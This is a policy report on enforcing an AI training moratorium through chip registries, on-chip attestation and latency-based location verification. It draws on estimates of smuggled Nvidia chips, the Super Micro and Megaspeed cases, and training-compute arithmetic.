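# On-chip governance and chip location verification as ways to enforce an AI training moratorium

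## The enforcement objection and what a verifier would need to know

On-chip governance uses functions in a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure to report on or restrict what the chip's owner does with it. It applies to AI chips, also known as AI accelerators or data-centre GPUs, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Chip location verification is a form of on-chip governance in which a chip gives a distant party evidence of where it is. American policy researchers promoted both ideas mainly as a way to keep exported chips from forbidden users. Some of those researchers, and some AI safety researchers, also see these ideas as a way to enforce a moratorium on AI training, meaning a binding halt to training runs above a stated size or capability.

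No AI training moratorium exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, have proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs. Today's safe AI applications would stay in use. Verification is key to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. People have disagreed since 2023 about whether anyone could verify compliance.

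### The objection since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also asked for large pools of computing power to be tracked, but did not explain how anyone would check that training had stopped.

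Critics raised the enforcement objection almost at once. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who saw "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" unless governments stepped in. It also reported a warning from Daniel Castro, of the industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that a pause would let China gain an advantage. Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates did not understand who could stop, and that he asked "would every country in the world agree to stop". *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the fullest version of the objection. It conflates three claims that need different answers: that nobody can see training, that whoever defects gains, and that no authority can stop a defector.

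The Brookings commentator argued that the US government lacks both the staff and the technology to check compliance, so a moratorium would depend on companies and universities certifying their own behaviour. Without a whistleblower, a violation would be "nearly impossible to detect". The commentator added that data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have endless permitted uses, unlike the uranium and centrifuges needed for nuclear weapons, which are hard to obtain and have few uses.

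The claim about defectors concerns incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody defected. Governments reason in a similar way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. But the incentive to defect depends partly on secrecy, because a rival that detects a breach early can resume its own training before the defector has gained much. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a side that has enough confidence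 that the other is constrained too. Verification needs to be fast as well as accurate, because a verifier who takes four months to notice a three-month training run will discover it only after the model is finished.

Authority to order a moratorium is mostly a question for lawyers and diplomats. The Brookings commentator found no federal or state body with clear power to order one, expected a First Amendment challenge, and pointed out that an American order would have no force abroad. These objections may be right, and chips cannot supply the missing legal authority. But the commentator also granted that Congress has broad, if limited, power over commerce, and Ng made an exception for governments. A legislature might therefore remove the obstacle at home, but a moratorium that extends abroad requires an agreement, and the parties will want to know whether the others are keeping it.

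The objection has persisted since the six-month proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, including coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He said that pacing does not mean halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, of which only the first concerns enforcement: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible.

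Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Much of the disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. If it takes only a year or two, the American lead might be long enough, and a domestic rule would suffice. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the lead, which would probably make an agreement with China necessary. Preparing to verify an agreement is a more modest proposal than a pause and has wider support. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 call by over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated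 AI research through international coordination.

### Why chips are the proposed handle

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone who has it can easily copy and send anywhere, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four related properties of compute. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them. Compute is quantifiable. Finally, a very small number of firms control the steps in chip production.

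In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name the main companies in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is among the few suppliers of the machines TSMC needs. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule aimed at those chips would leave nearly all other computing alone.

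This answers the comparison with uranium fairly directly. Computing power is readily accessible in the quantities that a student or a small company needs, but only a handful of developers assemble tens of thousands of AI chips. The answer holds as long as dangerous models require computing on that scale. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. A moratorium defined by a fixed amount of computation would therefore become less strict over time unless someone kept lowering the limit.

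A large data centre is harder to detect if its owner wants to hide it or spreads the work over many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore advises governments to track chips and their supply chain rather than count on finding secret data centres.

Chips can be tracked with paper records and inspectors. The idea that the chip itself might also enforce part of the rule got its usual name in January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. The report, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduced "on-chip governance mechanisms" as "secure physical mechanisms built directly into chips or associated hardware". It proposed that chips help their users prove claims about their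 work, such as the amount of computation in a training run, and that some chips stop working unless their licence is periodically renewed.

### Training runs, firmware, keys and attestation

A training run is a long computation that feeds data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers link them with very fast connections into a cluster that behaves much like one machine.

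Each chip starts up under the control of firmware, low-level software that runs beneath the user's programs. Firmware can permit or block chip functions, and the manufacturer can update it after sale, so it is an obvious place to put a rule. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms may need no new circuits, only changes to firmware or drivers that build on existing features. One such feature is secure boot, in which the chip checks at start-up that its firmware comes from an approved source and has not changed.

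That check relies on a digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key is a secret number that produces signatures. The owner can share the public key with anyone, who can then use it to check whether a signature came from the matching private key and whether the message has changed since it was signed. If a manufacturer puts a different private key in every chip and keeps a list of the public keys, a distant party can tell the chips apart by their signatures.

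An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state, which a distant party can check. In a typical exchange, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with a digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, the fingerprint identifies the firmware, and the random number shows that the response is not a recording of an earlier one. CNAS noted that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications.

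Anyone who extracts the private key from a chip can sign in that chip's name from any other computer. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem for remote location checks. Google owns the chips it checks, so it has good reason to keep their keys safe. But under a moratorium, the owner may be the one trying to cheat, and it would have the chip in its own building and as much time as it likes to take it apart.

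### How much hardware a training run takes

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips run below peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

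A US executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. A run of that size would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%. At that rate, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, and 10^26 divided by this figure is about 29,000.

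The same run would take 1,000 days on 2,900 chips, or 29 days on 100,000 chips, about 290 times as many as a 345-chip room holds.

One such room would need about 23 years on its own, so a verifier can ignore small installations unless their owners link many of them together. Linking is a serious concern because six sites of around 5,000 chips, the size Scher and Thiergart worry about, could complete the run in 96 days.

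The formula also gives a minimum number of chips that doesn't depend on anyone's utilisation figure. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs at least 11,600 chips of this speed. The threshold matters just as much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible first ceiling, and a run of that size needs only 2,900 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Verifiers would have to track many more owners under the lower ceiling.

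### Verification, enforcement and export control

Verification means finding out whether somebody is keeping a rule, while enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach. Al Ramiah and colleagues use taxation as an example, where an audit is verification, and withholding tax from wages or collecting arrears is enforcement. Similarly, a chip that records its computation serves verification, and one that stops at a set limit serves enforcement. The two can support each other even where the technology is poor. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could adopt the same presumption. They are warier of mechanisms that both verify and enforce, because whoever can switch off a rival's chips has considerable power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

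Enforcing a moratorium also requires different information about a chip than enforcing export controls does. Export controls keep chips from some users and let the rest train whatever they like, while a moratorium bans some kinds of work for every user, including the American companies that export rules don't cover. Proof that a chip is in Texas with its registered owner would not show whether it is being used in a forbidden training run.

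Most of the mechanisms were proposed for export controls. The CNAS paper named these as the promising near-term use and put international agreements later. A second paper from the think tank, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), starts from the difficulty of targeting chip export controls well, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, also deals with exported chips. The main exception is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor and sealed enclosure that would apply updatable rules to an AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed it with international governance in mind.

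The difference in origin affects who has to trust whom. In export control, the American government does the checking, with possible help from the American company that designed the chip. Under a treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would each need to trust reports from chips designed in the other's country. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on the chip's own features.

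### The verifier's questions

A verifier of a moratorium would need to know which AI chips exist, who owns them, where they are, what they are able or permitted to do, and what they have done. The verifier would also need a reason to trust any of this information that comes from the hardware itself.

Baker and colleagues divide verification by whether the owner has declared the work. For declared work, the verifier checks that the computation was what the owner claims and that it followed the rules. For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all the chip time in known data centres. It must also make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips, because even a perfect record of the known chips is of little use if 29,000 others are running at a site inspectors don't know about.

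Even accounting for the known chips is demanding. The 10^26 FLOP run worked out above uses about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). A country with a million such chips would have 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. To rule out a hidden run of that size by arithmetic alone, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of those hours, because the run would take only about 0.8% of them. If the ceiling were 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.08%. Limits on how chips connect could relax this requirement, since idle hours scattered over thousands of separate machines are hard to combine into a single run.

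## Counting the chips, including those already sold

A verifier who must rule out a hidden cluster of 29,000 chips needs a list of all existing chips. The proposed chip registry would record the owner and declared location of every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Registering future chips would be mostly bookkeeping. Chips already in use are harder to register because their records are scattered among many companies, and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them to locations that sellers have no record of.

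### How a registry would work

The manufacturer would create a chip's entry at the factory, recording its serial number, its model and the public key that matches the private key inside the chip. The key matters more than the serial number because anyone can print a false number on a casing, while an attestation signed with the private key ties the chip to its entry.

The entry would then follow the chip from owner to owner, for example from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a data-centre operator. If seller and buyer both have to report each transfer, a false report by one will not match the other's. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. It suggests the US Commerce Department's export-control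 bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties. These suit an American export rule, but China would probably not accept an American agency keeping a treaty's records. The parties would therefore need a joint body, or two national registries that each side could inspect.

Some transfer reporting already exists. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both measures apply to particular countries, whereas a moratorium registry would have to cover every country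 with a significant number of chips, including the United States.

Destruction needs a certificate because an owner who wants chips off the books can report working ones as scrap. An inspector would have to check the chip's identity, watch its destruction and close the entry. The registry should then balance like a warehouse inventory:

missing chips = chips made − chips certified destroyed − chips found

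The tolerance of 29,000 Nvidia H100s is about 0.15% of the computing power of the world's AI chips, which was roughly equal to 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Estimates from public information are much less precise. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lists corrections to its widely used data on chip ownership, records an accounting error found in April 2026 that had inflated the world total by about 5%. A verifier would therefore have to match individual chips to individual entries.

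### Where in the supply chain to count

Chip production has a few bottlenecks. The first is TSMC, which makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It makes the processors on silicon wafers, each holding about 60 processors of the H100's size. The number of wafers gives an upper limit on the number of chips, but the actual number is lower because some processors are defective.

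High-bandwidth memory gives a second limit. It comes in stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of these stacks. An H100 uses five working stacks, so a verifier who knows how many the memory makers delivered can independently check the chip designer's figures.

The best time to open a chip's registry entry is probably at packaging, when a factory joins the processor and memory into one component and tests it. The verifier can then count working chips before they disperse. Governments already place duties on the companies involved. Under US rules, fabricators and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers fall under export controls. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

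Server assembly is the last useful point for counting chips. Assemblers commonly install eight chips in a server, and they could link each chip's entry to a particular machine and customer. But there are many assemblers, and the large known smuggling cases involve finished servers. Counting new chips up to the packaging stage looks feasible, but tracking them after assembly is much harder.

### How many chips exist and who has them

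Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

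Those figures are already old. The world stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which means about 13 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through 2026, about 33 million more arrived, and the stock is now above 50 million. Shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

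Concentrated ownership makes verification easier. At the end of 2025, five companies, all subject to American law, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, and they could register it from their own records. But the other 29% was still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about 200 times the number needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The owner of a chip is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which cloud companies identify their clients, to learn how China uses rented chips. A moratorium would need the same information about customers everywhere, because a registry of owners would list the cloud company rather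 than the developer renting its chips.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the Chinese total, which implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because public information about those systems is limited.

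Legal sales have added fewer chips to China's stock than they might have. The United States began allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Fewer sales to China are a success for export control, but the enforcers of a moratorium could monitor a chip sold openly to a Chinese buyer more easily than a smuggled one.

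A registry that starts at TSMC would miss Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But 4% of Nvidia's output could be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, enough for many forbidden training runs. An agreement would therefore have to let inspectors count chips at Chinese factories too. Tracking deliveries of foreign memory would be a useful check in the meantime, but it would become less reliable as Chinese memory makers improve.

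### How many chips smugglers have taken

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also denied selling restricted chips to anyone Nvidia believed was diverting them to China. He blamed a supply chain with many tiers, according to *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026). Nvidia had long maintained that it had no evidence of diversion, so the admission largely settles whether chips are being smuggled, but not how many.

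The best-known estimate, from CNAS (2025), is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS used news reports to estimate the likely number of Chinese vendors and multiplied it by the likely volume each one sold. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

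Epoch AI updated the estimate in April 2026 using two methods. On the export side, it counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it extended the CNAS calculation of vendors and volumes and got 700,000. The combined median is 660,000 through 2025, about as much computing power as one very large American data centre.

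| Estimate (90% range) | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | same as CNAS | same as CNAS | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since both later ones draw on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's export-side figure also depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted computing power. Epoch based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

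The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so this would be about a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are newer and more efficient.

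The largest single case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A registry that compared declared chips with the capacity of the declared site might have caught this early.

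The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less clear. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and an Nvidia audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversions falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Nvidia, Megaspeed and the US government argued for a year about whether 50,000 chips were missing. With a registry, they could have settled the question by matching serial numbers.

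### What the missing chips could compute

Suppose that 140,000 H100-equivalents are missing and that somebody gathers them into one cluster. Using the same assumptions as before, a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year:

140,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it lists as known, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The missing chips could match that in about 100 days, and they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. Today's largest runs are undisclosed, but training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and if that continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they are now near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The missing chips would need almost three years for one of those. Someone with a smuggled stock of this size could therefore repeatedly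 break a moratorium with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but could not keep up in an open race.

The number of chips is uncertain. The CNAS figure of 140,000 includes several kinds of chips, equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Training with 8-bit numbers could raise these FLOP totals, because an H100 is about twice as fast at that precision.

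The most important assumption is that somebody can gather and network the chips. Many went to China in small lots. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Their owners are presumably using them, and the stock mixes older and newer models that work poorly together in a single training run. The cluster would also need nearly 200 megawatts of power and fast connections between its chips. A private company would find all this very difficult, but a government could requisition or buy the chips, and a government is the adversary to plan for in a moratorium. The Super Micro case also suggests that some buyers receive chips in far larger lots.

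### Finding the chips already sold

Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips once, through owners' reports, inspections or monitoring at the factory, and then keeping track of them. For chips already sold, owners' declarations are the natural place to start. They are cheap to collect, and the large cloud companies have audited books and much to lose from lying. Holders of smuggled chips have less reason to come forward. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so owners there may not fear their own government, but a declaration could expose their suppliers. An amnesty would probably persuade more of them to declare their chips, but it would somewhat weaken export controls.

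Sales records can show whether the declarations account for all the chips sold. Nvidia knows what it shipped and to which direct customers, and outsiders can approximate the totals by dividing its revenue by chip prices, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Amazon's in-house chips are harder to estimate. Customs data sometimes reveal what company records miss. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, since China records where goods were made, other places record where they sent them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments,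 which is hard to explain without AI servers. Customs data don't show which building the chips went to after they crossed the border.

Inspectors can test a declared site directly without examining every chip. If 5% of the chips on a site's list are absent, checking 60 entries at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Catching a shortfall of 0.15% with the same probability takes about 2,000 checks. Inspectors must also prevent an owner from moving the same servers to the next site ahead of them, which they can do by visiting sites at the same time or by sealing the servers they have checked. They also need real access to the hardware. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visits to its data centres. According to Mollman, Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes. A seller can respond to such reluctance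 only by ending sales, but a treaty could treat a refusal as a presumed violation.

None of this finds an undeclared site. To find one, a verifier depends on intelligence agencies, which can follow shipments, intercept messages and watch for unexplained power use, and on people who know about the site. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and note the strong precedent for them. The smuggling cases support this. The Information reported that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, citing two people who know her. If that is accurate, two informants described a flow larger than the CNAS median estimate for all of 2024. But insiders can exaggerate, and a state hiding a cluster for military reasons can punish leaks much more severely than a smuggling ring can. Informants are more useful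 for telling inspectors where to look than for showing that nothing remains hidden.

### What replacement does to the unregistered stock

Growth in chip sales makes the registry more complete, because every new chip can be registered from the start. If registration had begun in January 2026, the 20 million H100-equivalents already in use would have made up under 40% of the world stock by the end of the year, and about 15% a year later if sales kept growing at the same rate. The share of smuggled chips would have fallen from about 3% to 0.5% over the same two years.

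Unfortunately, a moratorium caps the absolute amount of computation, so the number of unregistered chips matters rather than their share of the total stock. That number falls only as chips fail, wear out or are registered by their owners. If it falls by 10% a year, 660,000 H100-equivalents will take about 30 years to drop below 29,000. Even at 30% a year, it will take nearly nine. Companies may retire old chips sooner because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, but a government that wants a secret training run may not care about its electricity bill. A moratorium would also reduce demand for new chips, which would give owners a reason to keep the old ones running.

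A buy-back could speed this up, for example by offering a registered chip in exchange for an unregistered one. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let the same old chips train a more capable model each year. The most valuable step is to start registering chips early, because at 2026 rates of production, each month of delay adds nearly 3 million H100-equivalents that somebody will later have to find.

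## Checking where a chip is

A registry records where owners say their chips are, but someone still has to check, and inspectors can't keep revisiting millions of chips. Ping-based location verification would do part of the checking remotely, by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. It can show quite convincingly that a chip is not in a distant country, but it is much weaker at showing that the chip is in a particular building, which is closer to what a moratorium would require.

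### How a check works

Computer scientists developed most versions of the method to check whether cloud companies kept customers' data in the promised country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also worked on the CNAS report, applied it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024). A later outline with the same title draws on interviews with seven professors and describes the procedure in more detail.

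The verifier first sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. The landmarks time messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance on the local network. The chip's owner also has to prepare, because most data centres' firewalls block unexpected messages from outside.

When a check starts, the chip connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the declared location. Each landmark sends the chip a random number as a challenge, which the chip signs and returns as in any other attestation. The landmark checks the signature against the registry and records how long the reply took. It uses only its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. Each landmark repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, which is the one least affected by network traffic.

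Most AI chips can't run a network connection by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. That processor must not be able to sign them, or the verifier could locate a different machine.

Each landmark's shortest time gives the chip's maximum distance from that landmark, which defines a circle on the map. The chip must be inside all the circles, so the verifier compares the area where they overlap with the location in the registry. If the two don't match, or if the area includes a country where the chip is not allowed, the verifier measures again over hours or days. If a mismatch persists, the verifier has reason to question the owner and the network provider, and then to send an inspector.

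### From time to distance

The signal has to reach the chip and return, so the one-way distance can be no more than half of what the signal could cover in the measured time:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 150 km. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the maximum to 100 km. The formula counts the time the chip spends signing its reply as travel time, which makes the upper bound on distance looser but still valid.

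Suppose a landmark in Singapore is checking a chip whose owner has declared it in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. (Malaysia is a realistic choice, given the smuggling route Juniewicz inferred from trade data.) The shortest reply takes 3 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 450 km from the landmark, or 300 km if the signal travelled through fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip even at the speed of light. If the signature really came from the chip, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

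If the shortest reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,750 km away, almost as far as Shanghai. Even if the signal travels at the slower speed of light in fibre, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, which is far enough to reach Hainan. The chip could also be in Johor on a congested line, so the verifier has learned almost nothing about its location.

The asymmetry arises because many things can slow a signal down, but nothing can make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore rules out a distant chip, but a nearby chip can easily produce a slow one. In one example from Brass and Aarne, internet signals between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than signals between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. In another, a message from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km away, might travel 11,050 km and pass through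 Stockholm twice.

An owner can also delay replies deliberately, but this only widens the area where the chip might be. Brass and Aarne suggest a hard time limit. A chip that doesn't answer in time would not count as cleared, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Which speed to assume

The verifier has to decide whether to calculate a chip's maximum distance from a landmark with the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum, and the choice matters. In an example that Brass and Aarne base on real network data, the nearest landmark to a chip in Tokyo is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km at fibre speed, and they conclude that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. If the landmark is in Shanghai instead, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km at the same speed, and the verifier can't rule out China.

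At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the reply time from Tokyo would allow for a distance of 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, so an honest Japanese owner would fail this stricter test. Based on some experiments with real landmarks, Brass and Aarne expect this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A test based on fibre speed clears more honest owners, but it assumes that nobody has a faster connection, such as a radio or laser link.

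More landmarks would solve much of this problem. A landmark in Tokyo might get the chip's reply within a millisecond or two, which would clear the chip at either speed. The quality of the landmark's connection also matters. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* reports that, in measurements from one valley in British Columbia in September 2024, Amazon's servers replied several times faster than Microsoft's.

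The later outline would instead draw a curve from the landmarks' measurements of one another, set so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it. The curve gives tighter estimates than the physical limit, but roughly one real distance in 20 would exceed it. That error rate seems acceptable for deciding which sites to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

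### Ruling out a country and confirming a building

Export controls mostly require the verifier to rule out a few countries. Brass and Aarne treat this as a separate problem, and an easier one than finding a chip that could be anywhere. In the Johor example, the 3-millisecond reply places the chip within 450 km of Singapore. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply can't confirm that the chip is in Johor, but it is enough for an official enforcing a ban on exports to China, who only needs to know that the chip is not there.

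The verifier of a moratorium needs to locate chips precisely, because a hidden cluster might be only 20 km from the declared site. According to the later outline, researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and about as precisely in the United States using 450. Brass and Aarne cite newer algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. They say detecting large clusters would be impractical if the uncertainty were more than several kilometres.

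Locating chips precisely within China is especially difficult. According to the outline, China's internet filtering and network layout may cause longer delays and unexpected routes, but this is acceptable for export controls, which only need to detect that a chip has left the permitted countries. Under a moratorium, though, many of the chips to be located would be in China legitimately.

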